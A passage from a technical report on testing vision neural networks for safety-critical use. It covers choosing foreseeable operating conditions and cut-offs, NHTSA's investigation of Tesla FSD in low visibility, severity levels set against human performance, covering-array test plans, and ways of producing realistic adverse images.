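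For each candidate condition, the team should record where it came from, how often it is likely to occur, how serious a failure would be, whether the team kept it, and why. A team can reasonably drop a condition if it is impossible in the intended use, if a more severe test already covers it, or if it is rare enough given the harm a failure would cause. Being outside the operational design domain (ODD) is a good reason only if something reliably stops people from using the system there. In practice, teams probably drop conditions most often because they lack test images, which is not a good reason.

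Case studies suggest that trying to write all this down is useful even when the attempt fails. According to Daw and Holloway, applying the Overarching Properties to a neural network for peripheral detection exposed difficulties in specifying its ODD that other approaches had left implicit. Another team, working on a network that monitors an aircraft battery, could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because its data were not representative enough.

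### Setting a frequency cut-off

A frequency cut-off is the point below which a team treats a condition as too rare to include. The simplest kind is a percentile of past records. Suppose an airport has ten years of hourly visibility readings, 87,600 in all, and a fleet makes a million landings a year in similar weather.

| Visibility below | Readings | Share of readings | Landings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
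| 800 m | 876 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 400 m | 263 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 200 m | 88 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100 m | 9 | 0.01% | 100 |

With a cut-off at the 1st percentile, the team tests visibilities down to 800 metres. This covers 99% of the readings, but the fleet would still make 10,000 landings a year in untested conditions. Moving the cut-off to the 0.1th percentile extends the tests to 200 metres and reduces the number of such landings to 1,000.

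The percentile therefore means little until the team takes account of how often people will use the system and what happens if it fails. For any one condition, the chance per flight of a failure is roughly

$$P = u \times c \times f$$

where $u$ is the chance that the flight uses the system, $c$ is the chance that the condition is present when it does, and $f$ is the chance that the system then fails. If nobody has tested the condition, the cautious assumption is $f = 1$. For a system that steers on every landing, visibility below 200 metres gives $P = 1 \times 10^{-3} \times 1$, or one failure in a thousand flights. The usual numerical target for a catastrophic failure on a large aeroplane is about one in a billion flight hours. With one-hour flights, this single omission would exceed the target a million times over. Authorities use the target for equipment failures and not for software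 errors, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

The result looks much better for an emergency backup. If one flight in a million needs it, then $P = 10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} \times 1 = 10^{-9}$. That one condition would still use up the entire target, and the result depends heavily on assuming that emergencies are no more likely in fog. So for a system whose failure could be catastrophic, a percentile is rarely enough to justify ignoring a condition. A percentile can, however, separate the conditions in which the network has to work from those that the system only has to recognise and refuse. For a function that saves a driver some effort and does little harm if it fails, a cut-off at the 1st percentile may be sensible.

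Records also contain less information about rare conditions than their size suggests. Fog lasts for hours, so the nine readings below 100 metres could all come from a single night. The records also count hours rather than landings, so they may understate how many landings happen in fog, which is most common in the early morning, when many flights may arrive. A condition that never appears in the records may still occur. If it has a chance $p$ of occurring on any day, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent days is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about $p = 3/n$. Ten years (3,650 days) without a dust storm are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one every 1,200 days, assuming the climate is not changing.

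Traffic percentiles work in a similar way, except that preventability adds a second line. Suppose that a developer has recorded 10,000 cases in which a slower car moved into the lane ahead, each time travelling 10 metres per second slower than the car behind, and that the gap was less than 8 metres in 100 of them. A 1% cut-off makes gaps of 8 metres or more foreseeable. The original 2020 text of UN Regulation 157 also has a formula for when the automated car must avoid the collision. The time to collision at the moment the other car enters the lane must be greater than

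$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed. The 6 is a braking rate and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay. For 10 metres per second the result is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other conditions of the rule hold, the car has to avoid a collision when the gap is 15 metres. A gap of 10 metres is foreseeable but not preventable under the formula, so a collision would not break this requirement. Testers should still include it, because hard braking could make the impact much less severe.

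The team should choose its cut-off before it sees any test results. Otherwise, if the network starts to fail when visibility drops to 400 metres, the team will be strongly tempted to decide that visibilities below 450 metres are not foreseeable.

### The list for the runway network

Paul and colleagues identify two failure conditions for the runway network itself and say there are others. The first is a robustness failure, in which the training data lack common disturbances. In their example, an image with slight noise, tilt or stretching leads to an incorrect steering correction. The second is a change in the nature of the inputs over time, for instance after a sensor update, recalibration or change of processor. An input filter then rejects the unfamiliar images, and the network produces no output.

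To find conditions that can cause robustness failures, a team can compare the training data with the intended use. In the proposed system, the largest gap is in camera position. The system has cameras on the nose, the left wing and the right wing, each feeding its own network, but the public dataset contains only views from the right wing. Two of the three views would therefore be new to their networks on every landing. This gap is understandable in a research project that borrowed an existing dataset, but a team that applied a frequency cut-off only to weather records would miss it.

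The same study gives some idea of how much such a gap can increase error. On night images, the three networks trained only on morning, afternoon or overcast images had combined mean squared errors between 69 and 103. The network trained only on night images had an error of 22, and the one trained on all four conditions had an error of 16. The single-condition networks were all trained on about the same number of images, so the amount of data does not explain why leaving out night made the error at least three times as large. This ratio may not hold for tilt or fog, which may affect the images quite differently.

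Many changes over time are easier to foresee because people plan them. An airline knows roughly when it will replace cameras, and the manufacturer knows when it will issue new camera software. The team should look for these conditions in maintenance schedules and lists of approved spare parts. It should also question whether the failure will be a missing output. A small drift in calibration could change the image enough to mislead the network but too little for the filter to reject it, and the aircraft would receive a wrong correction.

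With a cut-off of 0.1% of landings, part of the team's record might look like this. The frequencies are invented.

| Candidate | Source | Frequency | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Intended use | 25% of landings | Keep. Emergencies also happen at night. |
| Views from the nose and left wing | System design | Every landing | Keep. The training data contain neither view. |
| Visibility of 200 to 800 m | Weather records | 0.9% of landings | Keep. It is above the cut-off. |
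| Visibility below 200 m | Weather records | 0.1% of landings | Keep, but only to test whether the system refuses to steer. |
| Camera tilted by 1 degree | Hazard assessment, maintenance log | 0.05% of landings | Keep despite the cut-off. The error gives no warning and lasts until someone repairs the mount. |
| Replacement camera with different contrast | Hazard assessment | Once per camera every five years | Keep. Every aircraft will eventually have one. |
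| Volcanic ash on the runway | Expert review | None in ten years | Drop. The airport closes the runway. Reconsider if the airline adds airports near active volcanoes. |
| Markings repainted to mislead the camera | Expert review | Unknown | Pass to the security team. This is an adversarial input. |

The camera tilt shows why the team cannot apply the cut-off automatically. Fog affects one landing and then clears, but a bent mount affects every landing the aircraft makes until someone notices it. A fleet-wide average hides this because almost all of the risk falls on one aircraft.

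An entry such as "visibility of 200 to 800 m" still covers a range, so before testing, the team has to divide it into severity levels and decide which conditions to combine.

### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, behaves in poor visibility. This widely used driver-assistance system relies on cameras alone to steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crash reports and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgrade means that the agency has enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem. It is not a finding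 that the system has a defect.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the engineering analysis, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The alleged defect involves Tesla's degradation detection system, which is supposed to notice when conditions such as glare or fog keep the cameras from seeing well enough, and to warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in similar surroundings in Tesla's responses. In each of these crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

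These conditions were foreseeable under any of the definitions above. NHTSA described them in its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) as "relatively common traffic occurrences". Tesla had also foreseen the general problem. It developed the detection system when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, more than two years before the fatal crash of November 2023. Listing the condition was evidently not enough, because a team also needs to know at what density of fog or strength of glare the cameras become unreliable, and whether the warning comes early enough for a driver to act.

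In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of this information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It requested the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with physical measures of severity such as visibility range. If Tesla has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from that in ideal conditions. NHTSA also asked how many training, validation and test examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. A company that had kept the kind of record described above could use it to answer many of these questions.

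The boundaries of a condition can depend on the equipment. The letter's definition of reduced visibility, for example, includes only circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. A tester who adopted this definition would have to add worn wipers and a failed headlight as separate conditions, since either could turn ordinary rain or darkness into reduced visibility.

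NHTSA also asks Tesla whether several public statements are accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. Tesla can expect a driver who has read such statements to leave the system on in fog, whatever the instructions say about supervision. Its use in fog is therefore foreseeable, even if the engineers never intended it.

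The failure rate can't be calculated from the crash counts, because nobody has published the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA has requested monthly mileage under each driving mode. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed.

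Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter, and NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents. By early December 2026, there appeared to have been no recall or announcement that the case had closed. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首*, from the Chinese motoring column 试驾备忘录 (2026), still treated the investigation as active on 5 December, although the article is labelled as AI-generated.

### The objection that the list never ends

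A sceptic could say that all of this gives a false sense of order, because new conditions can always arise and people call a condition foreseeable only after it has caused an accident. Paul and colleagues concede much of this. They expect the foreseeable operating conditions to be unbounded for most practical purposes, so the network could always meet a normal-looking input that it has not trained on and give a wrong answer. They add that it is hard to prove mathematically that anyone has identified every failure condition of such a system.

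The set of possible foggy images is unbounded, but visibility is a single quantity with a range that a team can write down and sample. The same is true of the sun's height or the tilt of a camera. The number of such quantities that matter for a given sensor is large but probably manageable. Sampling these ranges leaves out any quantity that nobody has thought of, and it helps only if the network behaves smoothly between the tested values, which engineers cannot take for granted, as the previous section explained.

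Teams can estimate how likely they are to meet a kind of condition they have not yet recorded. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If reviewers classify the conditions in each of 10,000 recorded landings and 12 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next landing will bring a new kind is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. That is still very high for a system whose failure could be catastrophic. If the figure falls as the records grow, the list is getting closer to complete for practical purposes. But the estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide conditions into kinds, and it doesn't measure whether the next new kind will be harmless.

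Because the network may not avoid every wrong answer, Paul and colleagues rely mainly on other parts of the aircraft to detect errors or limit their effects. In their design, the flight management system must announce a failure when the steering corrections from all three cameras disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The great advantage of this check is that nobody needs to have foreseen the cause of the error. It should work well against a dirty lens or a bent mount if the designers also specify what happens when only one camera disagrees. It is much weaker against fog or low sun, which can affect all three cameras at once. If the three networks were trained on the same data, they may well make similar errors, which would not trigger the announcement. It is therefore most important for the team to list the conditions that affect every camera together.

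The complaint about hindsight has limited force for the conditions that have caused trouble so far. People knew that drivers meet glare and fog before any of the Tesla crashes. The crashes may have revealed how poorly the detection system coped with those conditions, but a test could have measured that in advance. Hindsight is a more serious problem for unusual combinations of conditions, and for judging whether a particular omission was reasonable. A dated record helps in these cases because it lets an investigator see what the team knew, what frequency it assumed and why it dropped a condition, instead of judging the decision by its outcome.

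The record also goes out of date, so someone has to review the list again when the airline adds an airport, a supplier changes the camera, or another operator reports an accident in conditions the team had dropped. If the team dropped a condition because it seemed too rare, they can decide in advance how many occurrences would prompt a review. For example, if they assumed that dust storms affect fewer than one landing in 100,000, two affected landings in the first 10,000 are a strong reason to reconsider.

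## Turning the conditions into a set of tests

Engineers turn a list of conditions into a test plan by giving each condition a parameter, such as visibility in metres, then choosing a range and a few severity levels within it. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods recommends describing the type, variability and intensity of each disturbance, and giving a justification.

### Parameters, ranges and severity levels

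Some levels should lie inside the operational design domain (ODD), one at its limit, and one just beyond it. The levels inside show how performance declines. The level at the limit is the worst condition in which the system still has to work. The level just beyond shows whether the system has any margin and whether it detects that it should stop.

At the German Aerospace Center, Lukić, Sprockhoff and colleagues (2023) tried this in a flight simulator with a program that detects other aircraft. Their ODD allowed a height difference of up to 100 feet and a combined speed of up to 500 knots. When an airliner passed at a height difference of 100 feet, the program detected it at three of eight logged positions. The result was the same at 200 feet, which is outside the ODD. The 100-foot limit may therefore be stricter than necessary, although one pass at each height difference is very little evidence.

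For the runway network, a team might choose these levels for daytime landings. The numbers are invented.

| Parameter | Mild | Middle | ODD limit | Just beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 800 m | 400 m | 200 m | 150 m |
| Height of the visible sun | 40° | 15° | 5° | 3° |
| Camera tilt | 0° | 0.5° | 1° | 1.5° |
| Motion blur | 0 pixels | 4 pixels | 8 pixels | 12 pixels |
| Lens area covered by dirt | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
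| Water on the runway | 0 mm | 1 mm | 3 mm | 4 mm |

Night landings need a separate plan, with the brightness of the runway lights in place of the sun's height.

A physical unit helps only if it reflects what makes the task hard. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested programs that find missing people in drone images. It scaled motion blur to the size of the image, so the highest level was 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 pixels in the other. Most of the people in both datasets were between 32 and 96 pixels across, so the same blur level smeared a person far more in the first dataset than in the second. For the runway network, a better measure of blur would be its length relative to the width of the painted centreline.

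Numbered levels without units are worse. ImageNet-C and similar benchmarks give each corruption five levels. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each level changes an image. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a lower number means a bigger change. A fall of 10 decibels means that the mean squared difference between the pixels is ten times as large.

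| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Saturation | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

By this measure, the strongest JPEG compression changes an image less than the weakest brightness setting, and elastic distortion is milder at level 3 than at level 1. If a model scores better at level 3 than at level 2, the level 3 test may simply have been easier.

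Vinaykumar and Kamasani guard against this with an automatic check. For each corruption, they name a measurable property, such as contrast, and the direction it should change. The property's average over 20 fixed images must then move in that direction from each level to the next. Where they can, they also state levels in physical units. For example, their low-light levels darken the image by 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 photographic stops. Each stop halves the light, so the darkest level leaves about 4.5% of the original light.

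Even a well-measured level doesn't indicate how hard the task will be. Their smoke and dust reduce contrast almost equally, but at the highest level one detector found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust. Corruptions with equal measurements may also look unequally strong to people. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for programs that estimate motion and depth, uses a similarity score on which 1 means an identical image. It sets the score at 0.7 for blur and weather but 0.2 for noise so that the corruptions look about equally strong.

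### Setting the highest level

The top of the range can be a physical limit, a percentile of recorded conditions, or the point at which people can no longer do the task.

A physical limit is easy to defend but often uninformative. Dirt can cover 100% of a lens, but no network could steer with that camera, so the test can only show whether the system detects the blockage. A percentile suits weather, because airports keep records of it. In the earlier example, 0.1% of readings fell below 200 metres, the ODD limit in the table above. Percentiles are much less useful for lens dirt or camera tilt, because few operators measure them.

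A limit based on human performance makes most sense when the system replaces a person. If pilots can still find the centreline in fog when visibility is 200 metres, and the network loses it at 400, the network is worse than the pilot it replaces, however rare such fog may be. This kind of limit is harder to set because someone has to measure what people can do.

### Limits based on human performance

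Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, worked out a way to do this for image recognition. They could not use the settings of their image-editing software as a scale, because the same setting affects different images differently. Brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see, while brightening a bright one hides them. They used a measure of visual change instead:

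$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. A $\Delta_v$ of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means nothing recognisable is left. The researchers also set $\Delta_v$ to 0 if the alteration was invisible or improved the image.

About 2,000 people took part online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants had to decide whether it contained a car. The researchers used eight alterations, including frost, blur and reduced contrast, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. Five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers then sorted the images by $\Delta_v$ and looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals.

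For frost, this point was 0.84. A second limit, 0.91 for frost, is where people's answers stop matching the ones they gave for the original images, whether or not those answers were correct. The accuracy limits ranged from 0.48 for random colour changes to 0.98 for defocus blur. Each accuracy limit becomes a requirement that a model be at least as accurate on images altered up to that limit as on the originals.

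None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this result overstates how badly they did. On ordinary photographs, the models' accuracy fell by at most about half a percentage point. To pass, a model had to do better on the altered images than on the originals by more than the measurement uncertainty, so even a model that lost no accuracy would usually have failed. The drops were more serious on very small images, where one model lost 8 percentage points when the contrast changed.

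The limits do not transfer well to other images. The frost limit was 0.84 for ordinary photographs but 0.61 for the small ones, so a runway team would have to run its own experiment with pilots and runway images. The team should probably also show each image for more than 200 milliseconds. The short exposure makes the comparison with a network fairer, but a pilot watches the runway for many seconds and may manage in much thicker fog than the experiment would suggest.

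A larger study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), collected about 120,000 answers from 7,718 people, with 14 alterations and 16 categories of object. People's accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster after a turning point. A plan with few levels should therefore put them close together around the point where performance starts to drop, if the team can find it with a trial run. The five fixed levels of ImageNet-C covered only 33% to 59% of the range of visual change, depending on the corruption. For one kind of noise, they left out almost all of the milder half, which was enough to change which of two models looked more robust.

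None of the 21 models in that study matched people's accuracy over the whole range, but three beat people on very noisy images. Tests that stop at the limit of human perception would miss this, and the range beyond that limit may matter most for a system meant to work where pilots can't. The study also gives a reason to keep conditions that look alike, because people coped equally well with four kinds of noise, while most of the networks handled some kinds better than others.

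*DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to object detection by splitting the task into finding an object and naming it. Of two detectors with the same overall score for detecting people, one was better at finding them and the other at recognising what it had found. Reusing the answers from one subtask in experiments on another can save a third of the participants' time. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2025) has since built this kind of requirement into a process for writing safety arguments.

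### Combining the conditions

Fog, a dirty lens and a wet runway can all occur during the same landing. With six parameters at three levels each, there are $3^6 = 729$ combinations. Testers could run all of them in a simulator, but not in real flights.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every combination of a few parameters instead of all six. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six parameters, and each pair has 9 combinations of levels, which makes 135 in all. One test covers 15 of them at once, so at least 9 tests are necessary. The true minimum is 12, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019). A covering array is a table of tests that includes every such combination at least once. This one covers every pair of levels for the runway network:

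| Test | Visibility | Sun | Tilt | Blur | Dirt | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 m | 40° | 0.5° | 0 px | 0% | 1 mm |
| 2 | 400 m | 40° | 0° | 4 px | 0% | 0 mm |
| 3 | 800 m | 15° | 0° | 0 px | 5% | 0 mm |
| 4 | 400 m | 15° | 1° | 8 px | 5% | 1 mm |
| 5 | 200 m | 15° | 0.5° | 4 px | 10% | 1 mm |
| 6 | 400 m | 5° | 0.5° | 4 px | 5% | 3 mm |
| 7 | 200 m | 5° | 0° | 8 px | 0% | 3 mm |
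| 8 | 800 m | 5° | 1° | 8 px | 10% | 0 mm |
| 9 | 200 m | 40° | 1° | 0 px | 10% | 3 mm |
| 10 | 800 m | 15° | 1° | 4 px | 0% | 3 mm |
| 11 | 200 m | 40° | 0.5° | 8 px | 5% | 0 mm |
| 12 | 400 m | 5° | 0° | 0 px | 10% | 1 mm |

A reader can check this with any two columns. For example, visibility of 200 metres appears with a tilt of 0° in test 7, 0.5° in tests 5 and 11, and 1° in test 9.

Covering every triple takes more tests, because there are 20 ways to choose three parameters and each has 27 combinations of values, making 540 triples in all. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) reports from earlier work that the minimum is 33 tests, which is still less than 5% of the full set of 729.

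Engineers rarely build such tables by hand. Free generators such as ACTS and PICT produce them, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes ready-made ones. According to Grömping's *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, the NIST library holds 21,964 arrays, some much larger than the smallest known arrays with the same coverage. The extra rows matter little in a simulator, but an array's size may be worth checking if every row requires a real flight.

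The array above leaves out the levels just beyond the ODD because the system should refuse to steer in those conditions, and once it refuses, the test gives no information about the other five parameters. If the third level of each parameter lay outside the ODD, 9 of the 12 tests would contain at least one such level, and only 3 would test the steering. Levels beyond the ODD are better tested one at a time, with the other five parameters mild.

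How the team divides conditions into parameters also determines which combinations the array is guaranteed to cover, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If the team combined the six parameters into two, "outside" and "camera", with 27 values each, covering every pair would take all 729 tests. If it made "weather" one parameter with the values fog, rain and low sun, no test could combine rain with low sun.

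### Whether small combinations are enough

Good evidence suggests that small combinations of parameters cause most failures in ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a failure typically involved one or two parameters and generally fewer than six. Hiess and Kampel cite analyses of failure reports in which most failures needed no more than four to six parameters. Testing pairs therefore finds many faults but not all. This pattern makes sense because a fault in conventional code often lies in a branch that depends on only a few conditions.

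A neural network has no such branches for each condition, and small disturbances may add up. Suppose that each of the six conditions adds 0.1 metres to the sideways error at its middle level and 0.2 metres at its limit, and that the team allows an error of up to 1 metre. The largest error in any of the 12 tests would be 0.8 metres, so the network would pass. But with the sun at 15° and the other five conditions at their limits, the error would be 1.1 metres. A team can guard against this by adding just one more test, with as many conditions as possible at their limits.

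There is much less evidence about learned models. *TestifAI* (2026) states that its method assumes small combinations are important, and notes that earlier combinatorial work on deep learning aimed at diverse inputs and did not predict how conditions interact. *DeepCT*, for example, which is covered in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), combines the states of neurons rather than operating conditions, and has the same weakness as neuron coverage. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a simulated car approached a stop sign partly hidden by a tree in extreme weather, and the perception system's models disagreed strongly for most of the approach. But this was a single case chosen as an illustration, and it does not show how many of the conditions were needed to cause the disagreement.

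A team can check whether the smaller plan is enough for its own model by running the full set once in a simulator and counting how many of the failures the smaller plan would have found. *M$^3$-Test* uses a complete library of tests this way. Running 729 tests of 1,000 images each would take little computing time for a network as small as the runway one. If the 12 tests reveal every kind of failure that the 729 do, the team has good reason to use the smaller plan for real flights, at least until it retrains the network.

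### Comparing the plans

The simplest plan changes one condition at a time. It starts with every parameter at its mild level, then moves each in turn to its other two levels, for 13 tests in all. If performance falls, the cause is obvious. But this plan never combines two adverse conditions, so it would miss a problem such as glare that is harmless on a dry runway but blinding on a wet one. ISO/IEC's draft requires testing each disturbance separately where possible, as well as testing meaningful combinations.

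A random plan picks each parameter's level by chance. Twelve random tests miss any given pair of levels with probability $(8/9)^{12}$, or about 24%. It takes about 67 random tests to have a 95% chance of covering every pair, compared with 12 chosen tests.

| Plan | Tests | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 13 | 56% | 26% |
| Random | 12 | about 76% | about 36% |
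| Every pair | 12 | 100% | at most 44% |
| Random | 33 | about 98% | about 71% |
| Every triple | 33 | 100% | 100% |
| Full | 729 | 100% | 100% |

Random plans have advantages that the table does not show. They can use any value in a range, such as a visibility of 330 metres, so they can find a failure that occurs only between 200 and 400 metres, which even the full plan would miss. With enough tests, the team can also estimate a failure rate if it draws the values according to how often they occur in service. A covering array can't provide this estimate because it includes rare combinations as often as common ones.

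In a scenario-based plan, each test is a situation that develops over time. For example, an aircraft might touch down in shade, roll into low sun and then cross a wet patch. Lukić and colleagues generate scenarios like this from a model, log the results as the aircraft move, and adjust the parameters for the next round. Scenarios can reveal timing failures that separate images would never show, such as a network needing three seconds to recover from glare. But they are slow to write, and people tend to write them about problems they already worry about.

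It makes sense for most teams to start by varying one condition at a time, since this also shows whether the levels are well chosen. They can then run a pairwise or three-way array and a few scenarios based on known incidents. A program that searches for failures can later explore the areas where performance was worst.

### Finding faults in a plan

A plan can look thorough and still be bad, and several of the common faults show up before the main tests begin.

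Empty cells are the easiest to find. As NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* explains, any set of tests covers some share of the possible combinations, even if it wasn't designed to. A team with 50,000 recorded landings can count the images for each pair of levels to find the pairs with none. Low sun on a wet runway may well be missing, because it is usually cloudy when it rains. The team then has to decide whether the missing combination is impossible or only rare.

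Test 7 in the array above combines dense fog with glare from a low sun, which is physically impossible. Visibility is roughly the distance over which fog removes 95% of a beam of light. If the fog is 100 metres deep, light from a sun 5° above the horizon travels about 1,150 metres through it. At a visibility of 200 metres, less than a ten-millionth of that light gets through, so the sun can't be visible. Software that adds fog and glare to an image separately would still produce the picture, but a model's failure on it would not be evidence that the model fails in real conditions.

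Deleting test 7 would leave seven other pairs untested, including 200 metres of visibility with a level camera. Raising the sun to 40° in that test instead leaves only one possible pair uncovered, a sun at 5° with a clean lens, which one extra test can cover. Many generators accept such restrictions and make the repair automatically. Ranges can also depend on each other, as Lukić and colleagues note, so the limit for one parameter may have to change with the value of another.

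Levels that are too mild are harder to recognise, because a robust model and an easy test give the same result. On one of the datasets in *AegisBench*, none of the three detectors lost more than 11% of its recall (the share of people it finds) in rain. The rain levels are 120, 350 and 800 streaks per million pixels, with no equivalent in millimetres per hour, so readers can't tell whether they represent drizzle or a storm. One remedy is to run the same test on a model that ought to fail. The runway team could use the network trained only on afternoon images. If even that network does well at the highest level of a condition, the level is probably too mild.

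A test level can also be too severe. At the darkest level in *AegisBench*, all three detectors found nobody on either dataset. This result matters to a rescue service, but it can't show which detector copes best or where each one begins to fail. An extra level between 2.9 and 4.5 stops would help. Likewise, if the runway team's network works at 400 metres and fails at 200, the team should add a test at 300.

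The team should make these corrections using an early version of the network and then, as with the frequency cut-off, finalize the plan before seeing any results from the version it intends to install.

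## Producing the adverse inputs and checking that they are realistic

A test plan may call for a visibility of 400 metres, a sun 15° above the horizon and 1 millimetre of water on the runway, but the team needs images that show these conditions. Engineers can record such images in service, create the conditions in a physical trial, render them in a simulator or alter existing images. The later methods in this list are usually cheaper, but their images are less likely to match what the camera will capture. Most teams will need a mixture, with simulated or altered images to cover the plan and enough real images to check that the others are realistic.

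### Recordings and physical trials

Recordings made in the real condition include effects that nobody thought to model, such as the way wet tarmac reflects runway lights. Their main drawback is the time it takes to collect them. In the earlier weather example, visibility fell below 400 metres on 0.3% of landings, so an airline would have to record about 33,000 landings to get 100 with visibility that low. Sending a crew out when forecasters expect fog is faster, but the crew will mostly record the kinds of fog that forecasters can predict.

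Recordings also tend to lack the worst cases, because pilots divert when the fog is too thick. Labelling is difficult too, because nobody can mark a centreline hidden by fog. The aircraft's true position has to come from another instrument, such as precise satellite navigation. Even in good visibility, labelling by hand is slow. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, built a network that reads airport signs and labelled only about 50 real images for it, taken from public cockpit videos. They warn that exhaustive testing on real images can be very expensive because of the labelling.

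In a physical trial, the team deliberately creates the condition, for instance by wetting the tarmac or smearing the lens. Trials suit equipment faults especially well, because an engineer can tilt a camera by 1° with a spacer on any day of the year. The team can also mount a clean camera beside a dirty one and record the same landing with both, producing pairs of images that differ in little except the dirt. But each trial needs an aircraft, a crew and a runway closed to other traffic, so the team can do only a few. Trials can also leave out effects that accompany the condition in real life. For example, a runway wetted by a tanker may lie under a blue sky, whereas after rain the whole scene is often dark.

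### Simulators

A simulator calculates the image a camera would record from a three-dimensional model of the scene, the position of the sun and the weather. Because the model contains the exact position of every object, the simulator can label each image automatically. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote a script that looked up the positions of signs in the airport database of the flight simulator FlightGear. It placed a virtual camera at random distances and angles along taxi routes at four airports, and saved each view with a box around the sign. An ordinary computer without a graphics processor produced about 30 labelled images a minute. At that speed, the full plan of 729 combinations from the previous section, with 1,000 images each, would take 17 days.

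Automatic labels can still be wrong. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the most common causes of their network's early failures were too few training images of a particular condition and mistakes in the simulator set-up that had slightly misplaced the boxes. After corrections, the network's average precision exceeded 99% on a test set that combined simulated and real images. Only about a quarter of the set was real, so the failure rate on real images could have been up to four times the combined rate. Separate results for real and simulated images would have been more informative.

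A network can also depend on quirks of the simulator, such as its exact grey for tarmac. The runway network's training and test images all came from X-Plane 11, so its test score would not expose this weakness. Testing with images from a different source is a partial remedy. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a dataset for finding runways during approach, includes images from flight simulators and several virtual globes, including Google Earth and Bing Maps, so that researchers can study how well a detector performs when the image source changes. If a network's error rises sharply from one simulator to another, it will probably also rise at a real runway.

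### Altering existing images

The method that takes the least work is to change the pixels of a real image whose correct answer is known. A corruption program does this with a fixed formula, in a fraction of a second per image. The answer stays correct because the aircraft has not moved.

The formula may leave out something important. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A simple physical model of the brightness $I$ of a pixel is

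$$I = J\,e^{-3D/V} + A\,(1-e^{-3D/V})$$

where $J$ is the brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $D$ is the distance to the object and $V$ is the visibility. At a visibility of 400 metres, a runway marking 50 metres away keeps 69% of its contrast, and one 400 metres away keeps 5%. A program that knows nothing about distance can only lay similar haze over both.

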